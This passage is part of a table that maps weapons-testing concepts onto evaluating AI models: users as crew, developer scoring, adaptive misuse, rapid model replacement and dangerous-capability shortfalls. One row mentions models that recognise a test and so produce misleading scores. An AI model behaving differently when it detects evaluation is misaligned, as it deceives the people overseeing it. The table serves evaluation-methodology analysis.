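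| Crew | User who describes the task, checks the answer and acts on it | Well if success needs both user and model; poorly if either can succeed alone |
| Wear and maintenance | Updates, settings and differences in access | Poorly; results vary, but copies of a model do not wear out |
| Scoring by an interested party | Scoring by a developer or an unreliable automated judge | Well, but the error can make a model look weaker as well as stronger |
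| Enemy who adapts | In ordinary use, usually nobody; in misuse, attackers and developers who respond to each other | Poorly in ordinary use; well in misuse |
| Testers who make a weapon look good | Model that recognises a test | In part; the scores mislead in the same way, but independence alone is no cure for the model's behaviour |
| Shortfall in combat | Shortfall in a dangerous ability | Reversed; the shortfall is a margin of safety, and the most skilled user matters most |
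| Service life of decades | Replacement within months | Poorly, except when an enemy makes a weapon's results obsolete just as fast |
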